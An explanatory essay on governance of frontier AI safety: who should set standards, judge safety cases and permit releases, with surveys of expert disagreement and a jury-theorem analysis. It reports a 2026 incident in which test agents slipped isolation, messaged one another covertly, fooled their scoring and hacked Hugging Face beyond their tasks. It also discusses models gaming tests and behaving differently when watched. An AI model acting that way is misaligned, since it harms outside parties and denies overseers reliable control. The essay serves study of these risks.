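# Who should hold authority over frontier AI safety: expert committees, governments or the leading developer

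## What has to be decided about frontier AI safety, and who decides it now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each generation can do things the last one could not, including some that are dangerous if people misuse them or if the model does them unasked. Someone therefore has to decide whether each model is safe enough to train, use and release. As of December 2026, the company that built the model nearly always makes that decision.

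### One decision and the ideas behind it

A company that has just trained a model clearly stronger than its last can use it internally to write code and run experiments, sell access to the public, or stop, which may mean shelving the model or breaking off work on the next one. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model named GPT 6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as the magazine Nautilus reported in *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

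Many safety decisions depend on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability beyond which a model requires stronger safeguards. A developer might specify in advance that a model needs tighter security and closer monitoring if it can do AI research unaided or guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Staff then test each new model against the threshold. Setting these thresholds is partly a technical matter and partly a judgement about how much danger other people should have to live with.

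The risk from a model depends on its reliability as well as its ability. A very able model that reliably did what its developers and users intended could still be misused, but it would not cause trouble of its own accord. Alignment is the work of making a model reliable in this way. It is hard because developers train a model rather than writing out its aims line by line. Training works largely by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted.

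A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. For the company with the new model, a case for internal testing might go like this. The model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company will run it only on machines with no route to the internet, and will keep copies of the model apart from one another. Monitoring software will watch what the copies do, and staff will shut them down if they misbehave. Serious harm to outsiders is therefore very unlikely. Evidence can support or undermine each of these claims, and if one is false, the conclusion may not hold. The argument also covers only the use it names, so a good case for a locked-down test does not justify a public release.

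### Five powers in one word

Authority is the recognised power to make a decision that others must follow. When people argue over who should have "authority" over frontier AI, they often have different decisions in mind. At least five powers go by that one name:

- Setting the standard: fixing the capability thresholds, and how much evidence a safety case needs.
- Judging the evidence: reading the test results and the safety case, and finding that this model does or does not meet the standard.
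- Permitting or stopping: giving or refusing the go-ahead for training, internal use or release.
- Enforcing: making the decision stick against a company that would rather ignore it, through inspections, fines or court orders.
- Answering for harm: paying, resigning or standing trial when things go wrong. For whoever bears it this is a duty. The matching power belongs to whoever can call that party to account, usually a court.

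One body can hold some of these powers and lack the rest. The US National Transportation Safety Board works out why an airliner crashed and recommends changes, but it cannot ground the fleet, as the Federal Aviation Administration can. A court can award damages for harm caused by a decision it had no say in. A company's safety team may write the thresholds and run the tests, but the chief executive may still overrule it.

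A body is advisory if it judges evidence but nobody has to follow its conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, acted as one in July 2026 when it urged AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious incidents in depth, ideally through independent researchers. It had no power to make any company comply. The Decoder reported the appeal in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

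Responsibility is a duty to make something safe and to answer for failure, with or without the power to decide. An engineer who must vouch for a bridge but cannot delay its opening has responsibility without authority. Proposals to make some party "responsible" for AI safety can mean giving that party a duty, power over others, or both.

### The Hugging Face incident

The incident behind METR's appeal began in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the main driver was a research model it used only internally, and that the models were running under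 reduced safeguards.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings on roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete in the intended way, and they worked together to fool the automatic scoring instead. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part, even though their written reasoning included recognition that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

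This is a clear failure of alignment, and it also shows how a safety case can fail. An argument for internal testing rests on the sort of claim that was false here, that the copies cannot communicate. A rule about public release would not have helped either, because the main model was not a public product. The decision that mattered was OpenAI's choice to run the test under those conditions. Hugging Face had no say in it, though it bore some of the consequences.

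OpenAI also held the information needed for a better decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's own technical report, the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. An outside body with the legal power to stop the test would have needed to know about those signs to use that power.

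The outside investigation that followed illustrates judging evidence without holding any of the other powers. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, as OpenAI announced when it disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. The outside investigators worked on seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request, within dates that OpenAI chose. Their scope did not include whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended or how good OpenAI's planned remedies were. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report.

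Despite these limits, the investigation was genuine. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps in their data and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that its researchers knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders next time. They said this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

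Anthropic, Google and Meta reported incidents of their own over the following weeks, and by late September companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of cases, according to Nautilus. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation of every US frontier developer, with outside audits and permanent evaluators working inside the companies, but the White House chose a lighter approach.

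### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The six executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which is best known for the chips that others use to train their models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

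The signatories agreed that each company should have four layers of control, whose wording Republic World quoted at length in *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
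3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, and gives nobody outside the companies a way to enforce it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the writer compared it with security agreements they had negotiated at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign investments. Those agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and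 the writer found the firmer word "will" only in their promise to meet regularly. That reading is slightly too harsh, because the closing lines state that the companies "are committed to doing this".

Of the five powers, the accord leaves standard-setting to the companies, who are to work out standards and best practices at their regular meetings. It defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies may "define what counts as safety", as quoted in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust claims, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow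 development.

The companies agreed to share only the power to judge the evidence. Eastland (2026) observed in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that this was a real change for an administration that had been suspicious of outside evaluators. But the companies share only a small part of this power. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked exactly as designed.

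Only the companies can permit or stop a training run or a release, because no layer lets an outsider halt one. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 gave the government early access to frontier models, but that access is voluntary, and the order did not authorise mandatory licensing (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

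The accord has no enforcement provisions, which critics were quick to point out. Congressman Ro Khanna wants the outside auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Though it looks modest, this change would have a large effect in practice, because a regulator would learn of a failed audit no later than the company's board. Several US states, the European Union and a bill before Congress go further than the accord in various ways.

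The remaining question is who answers for harm. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks hailed them for "accepting responsibility". The accord names nobody to whom they must answer. Existing law provides some accountability, and on the day of the signing a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Sacks points to existing law as the remedy for failures, but critics reply that it acts only after the harm has happened. That may be enough for a stolen password, but it is plainly not enough for the catastrophes that some of the signatories themselves warn about.

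Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and its text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". Three candidates are often proposed to hold the powers that the companies now keep: expert committees, governments and the leading developer.

### Three candidates

A committee of experts would consist of people who study AI systems and their dangers. It might set thresholds, judge safety cases, or both. The idea is attractive because many of the questions are technical and the experts would not have to sell the model or run for election. Expert bodies have so far mostly advised. For example, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) notes that a United Nations panel examined the Hugging Face incident and warned that the guardrails on AI were "unraveling". At the time of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to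 oversee AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work or whether anyone would have to obey it.

Governments can pass laws, inspect, fine and forbid, and in democracies they answer to voters. OpenAI itself has argued that democratic processes should decide questions about frontier AI. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists US government resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments disagree about how far to use their powers. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, MercoPress reported, Trump and the Argentine president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation in advance, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted common global rules. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials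 who are to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

The third candidate is the leading developer, the company whose models are the most capable at a given time. Under the first-developer proposal, the first project to reach a capability threshold would be responsible for safety at that level. The rationale is that this company meets the danger before anyone else and already has the model, the people who trained it and the computers to study it. Under the White House accord, by contrast, every company looks after its own technology, whether it is ahead or behind. Whether the first company would also gain some power over rivals that arrive later, or only carry a heavier burden than they do, depends on what "responsible" means.

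## Do experts agree on enough to settle questions of AI safety?

All three candidates would depend on specialists. An expert committee consists of them, a government has to hire or consult them, and the leading developer already employs many. So it matters whether two competent specialists who read the same safety case would reach the same verdict. In AI safety they often would not, though in some other fields they nearly always would.

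### What an aircraft inspector can rely on

Suppose an inspector finds a crack beside a rivet hole in an airliner's wing. Engineers know how cracks grow under the repeated loads of flight, so the inspector can estimate how long this one will take to become dangerous. Airlines and manufacturers have decades of records of earlier cracks, including some that caused crashes. The inspector measures the crack with an instrument, and engineers know how often that instrument misses a crack of a given length. The maintenance manual gives the length at which the aircraft must stay on the ground. A second inspector would almost certainly reach the same verdict, and if the two disagreed, they could measure again.

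Agreed foundations are the theory, measurements and standards of proof that nearly all specialists in a field accept and use to settle disputes. Specialists who share them can still be wrong, but their colleagues can show them why. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. His colleagues accepted the same physics he did, so they could calculate how much energy the reaction would release and how quickly the hot gas would lose it. Teller co-wrote the 1946 report that explained why the fire would not spread.

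Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, because specialists do not agree on how a very capable model would go wrong. It might consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it might fail erratically, in a different way each time. At a large machine-learning conference in April 2026, Anthropic researchers argued that erratic failure will dominate as tasks get harder. They gave models the same problem many times and found that on harder problems, a larger share of the error varied between attempts instead of recurring. They concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) takes the measurements seriously but rejects the conclusion. It objects that the method needs a known right answer to measure errors against, and that the open-ended situations that matter for governance do not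 have one.

This dispute matters because a regulator who expects accidents would choose different safeguards from one who expects scheming. Real incidents don't settle it. The attack on Hugging Face looks like an industrial accident caused by a botched test, but it also looks like several hundred agents working steadily towards a goal that nobody gave them. METR's reconstruction of the incident fits both descriptions.

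Developers have many records of small AI failures and, since the summer of 2026, some of larger ones, but nobody has records of an AI catastrophe, the risk people disagree about most. Insurers can price the risk of house fires because houses burn down every day. Estimates of extinction risk, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, rest instead on theory and expert judgement about events that have never happened, and there is no standard method for producing them.

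AI safety tests are less reliable than an inspector's instruments. Anthropic itself has warned other developers that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change the result (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). According to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. A model may also notice that it is being tested and change its behavior, whereas a physical crack stays the same during an inspection.

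AI developers mostly write and revise their own safety limits, whereas an airline cannot change the permitted crack length for its aircraft on its own authority. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other changes, new versions of the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a poor threshold may be sensible, but if a model passes under the new wording, outsiders have no shared standard of proof for deciding whether the model was safe or the threshold was too loose.

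### Alchemy, normal technology or engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, treat the disagreement as evidence that the field is immature. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they compare it to alchemy. By contrast, they write, practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn loudly about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger.

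Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because people who don't understand a technology can't build a powerful version of it. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, were nowhere near building a bomb. AI is an exception because companies grow models by training, and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not prove their thesis that everyone will die. It supports the much weaker claim that nobody knows enough to be confident.

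Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of that fear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and deny that this requires drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent. Their central argument is that AI's effects will take time, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change around it, and each step has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around them. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds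 of cases in real hospitals.

Faster progress at the laboratories does not by itself refute this view, since Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with their view because it came out of an internal test, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories offered no protection. They could fairly reply that it was a security failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation. Their policy argument also still holds. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against a takeover would do harm of their own, and they would rather reduce uncertainty and make society resilient.

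Many laboratory researchers hold a third view, that the dangers are real but can be reduced through experiment. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* sets out the case. Modern models learn from human writing, so they absorb a good deal about human values before anyone tries to instil them. Researchers also deliberately create small misaligned models to find out which remedies work. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. On that view, no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government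 research agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Dalrymple deserves credit for revising the estimate by a factor of about seven, since many people in this debate never change their minds. But a revision that large also shows how loosely the evidence constrains the estimate. An aircraft inspector would not change the estimated risk from a crack that much without a new measurement.

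Much of this disagreement is about whether a model's good behaviour while it is weak tells you how it will behave when it is strong. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks it does, and compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix one fault after another without a grand theory of crashes. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* responds with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and works for demons who are slow and rather stupid, but far too strong to fight. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, so he stops making mistakes and stops trying to escape. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies powers like their own. His good record shouldn't reassure them if he behaved well only because he had no alternative.

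The story assumes that the model has wanted to escape all along, which Decker would dispute. A person arrives in Hell already wanting to return to their life, but training shapes a model's aims as well as its conduct. The story still identifies the kind of test that would help, one that can distinguish a model that means well from one that is waiting for a chance to escape. No such test is generally accepted. Leike is optimistic only up to about this point. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, and that he hopes instead to build an AI researcher trustworthy enough to work out how.

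### How far apart the experts are

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies beneath the different estimates. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and published figures run from nearly zero to 99%. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were far apart:

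| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better than the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

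The respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tended to think that others exaggerate the danger. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Those who worried least also knew least about alignment research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because those things help with almost any goal. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better might narrow the gap. It might, but people who find a worry far-fetched don't usually read up on it, so their scepticism may be the reason they know little about the research.

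Safety researchers matter most to the comparison, but they made up only about 9% of respondents and came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply. The answers also predate the agents and incidents of 2026, and some of them will have changed. The broad agreement in the last row seems more robust: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. Most of these experts accept that the question is serious, including many who think the usual answers are overblown.

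Months of debate barely brought AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, closer together on the risks of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams over several months, with rewards for persuasive reasoning. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist ended with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

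Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters are clearly more reliable. People who choose to study extinction often already thought it likely, and superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within a year or two. When the institute checked the forecasts that had come due by 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, which slightly favours the specialists. But participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had little to do with how high they put the risk of extinction, so there was no simple way to pick out the better forecasters and adopt their estimate.

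The institute also ran a study with a smaller group and a narrower subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By the end, the participants could describe one another's positions quite well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They disagreed about how to weigh arguments when there is no data, and they expected few developments by 2030 to close much of the gap.

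Experts agree more about the nearer future. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began publishing in 2025 with more than 300 experts, mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Experts and superforecasters on the panel gave broadly similar answers, though where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Individual members' forecasts still varied a good deal. Even so, the wide gap between the groups in the 2022 tournament seems to come more from different views of what a very capable system would do than from different expectations of the technology.

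One might hope that experts agree more about concrete work than about the fate of humanity. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much they agree about such work. Baig, Joren and Benton needed human judgements to test whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They had a model write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, first alone and then in two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

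Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Researchers were always compared with those in the other pair, so the agreement was not only a result of discussion partners giving way to each other. For the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77%. The best AI model matched the chosen labels 60% of the time.

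The 77% comes from the clearest cases, after two rounds of filtering, though people often quote it as a measure of how far safety researchers agree. For researchers reading a proposal cold, 53% is the better guide. That figure has limits too. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that each proposal got only about ten minutes of attention. Ranking research ideas is also harder than checking a safety case, and reviewers in mature sciences disagree about grant proposals too. But the researchers also disagreed about how well particular techniques would work, a question that anyone judging a safety case based on those techniques would have to settle.

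### One risk report, two reasons for the same verdict

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave outside experts a safety argument to judge. Over 186 pages, the company assessed the chance of catastrophe from its models, including unreleased ones. It rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

Anthropic built the misalignment argument from eight claims. It says its models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers severe, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere very unlikely. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations should also do little harm, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. The other claims concern whether Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong and how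 likely it is that somebody misaligned a model on purpose.

Anthropic's claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in these models depends heavily on judgement. Its support comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how these models were trained, and direct tests of them. Anthropic judges that each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four lines are largely independent, but several may share the same error if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them. Specialists have no accepted way to work out how much the four lines overlap.

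METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but their main reason was different. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

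The experts' different reasons matter more than their shared verdict. If a model is safe because its training worked, the next model may well be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that reason will stop applying as models become more capable, which the company is working to achieve. Two experts who call a model safe for these different reasons have not agreed on whether its training worked.

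This review was fairly light. It was based on the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions. METR got much fuller access for a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but this did not settle matters. In February 2026 Anthropic had put the catastrophic risk from automated research at "very low", and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. By November, with extensive private data, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

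In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as the work of colleagues, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Other specialists cannot check that reading properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This makes it hard for the field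 to agree on foundations.

### Agreement on procedure

Experts agree far more readily about what developers should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about good practice, and 51 replied. Most respondents agreed with nearly all the statements. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, have outsiders audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and hire people to attack their systems to find weaknesses. Respondents from the laboratories were, on average, slightly more favourable to the statements than the rest.

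The respondents were a hand-picked group, many of them already involved in AI governance, and agreeing on audits is easy when nobody has said what would count as failing one. Still, their agreement had substance. The White House accord of September 2026 includes internal checks and outside evaluation, much as they had recommended three years earlier. Procedures also produce evidence. Without the outside reviews, nobody beyond Anthropic would know that its monitoring looked weaker from the inside.

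But the Anthropic reviews suggest that agreement on procedure would not decide a hard case. The company did much of what Schuett's respondents asked for. It tested its models, published most of its written argument and gave outside evaluators access to private material. Informed people still disagreed afterwards about whether a threshold had been crossed and why the models were safe.

Suppose someone had to use METR's October findings to permit or forbid the next model. The best guess is that the risk is low, but the evidence is not good enough to rule out misalignment. The same findings would justify permitting the model if the developer may proceed unless someone shows serious danger, but not if the developer must first show that the model is safe. The decision depends on who bears the burden of proof and how much risk is tolerable, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special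 standing to choose those for everyone else. In aviation, regulators settled most such questions long ago, so an inspector can follow the manual without thinking about them.

Rule-makers can require isolation, monitoring and a halt if either fails, even without an agreed probability of catastrophe, because most specialists accept those measures whatever their own estimates. Decisions are harder when all the listed precautions are in place and specialists still disagree about whether they are enough.

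### Waiting for scientific consensus

One response is to refuse permission until the experts agree. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence whose signatories included Hinton and Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

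The demand puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is defensible for a technology that might kill everyone. But it sets a much higher bar than earlier technologies had to clear. People flew long before engineers understood metal fatigue, and engineers learned a good deal about it from the Comet airliners that broke up in the air in 1954. A rule that required consensus in advance would have kept aircraft on the ground and prevented engineers from gathering much of the evidence that eventually produced the consensus. The signatories' strong reply is that the world survived the Comet crashes and investigators could try again. People disagree about whether anyone would survive a failure of superintelligence to investigate it.

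If the consensus never comes, the prohibition is permanent. Some signatories would gladly accept that. Others may imagine a pause of a decade while researchers catch up, but nothing in the tournaments or the surveys suggests that time and discussion alone will lead to agreement. Work on weaker models could continue and would produce more evidence, but no amount of it would persuade someone who thinks that a weak model's good behaviour reveals little about a strong one. Narayanan and Kapoor would also find it hard to join a consensus that superintelligence will be safe, since they doubt that the usual concept of superintelligence makes sense.

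The word "broad" allows for some dissenters, but the statement does not specify how many, or who counts as a scientist. In Field's survey, a poll of only academics and a poll of only safety researchers would have given opposite answers on whether people overstate the danger. Some body would therefore have to decide whose opinions count and whether agreement is broad enough, and it would in practice hold the power to permit superintelligence.

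## What can a committee of experts get right when its members disagree?

A committee of experts can be useful even when its members disagree. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a group's vote can be far more reliable than its individual members. AI committees often fail to meet the conditions his proof depends on, but those conditions help to show where such a committee would go wrong and what might improve it.

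### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a committee votes yes or no on a question with a right answer, such as whether a model can break out of its test environment. Condorcet assumed that members are competent, meaning each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no clue to whether another is. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the committee grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

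For an odd number of members n, each right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With 11 members and p = 0.6, the sum is about 75%. With 101 members it is about 98%. But if p is 0.4, the majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and a larger committee does even worse.

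Low agreement among experts does not show that they lack competence. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about 53% of the time when they compared proposals cold. If two independent judges are each right with probability p, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability p² + (1 − p)². If one proposal in each pair was better, 53% agreement fits judges who are each right about 62% of the time, and a committee of 11 such judges would be right about 80% of the time. But it fits equally well with judges who are each right only 38% of the time, whose committee would be right about 20% of the time. Agreement alone cannot distinguish the two committees, so somebody has to check their judgements against results.

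Committee members who vote in secret may still not be independent. If they have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or made the same assumption, they tend to be right or wrong together. This is a particular risk for an AI committee, because most of what anyone knows about a new model comes from the company that built it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found this problem in the United Nations panel. The panel warns in its report that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

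Suppose all 11 members assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. When the assumption is true, each member judges the model correctly with probability 0.7, and when it is false, with probability 0.3. If the assumption is true 75% of the time, each member is right 60% of the time, and the majority is right about 71% of the time, compared with 75% if the members judged independently. A committee of 101 reaches only 75%, compared with 98% for independent members. Adding more members cannot raise its accuracy above 75%, the chance that the shared assumption is true. Nobody can detect the error from the vote split either, because in a large committee about 70% of members back the winning side whether the assumption is true or false.

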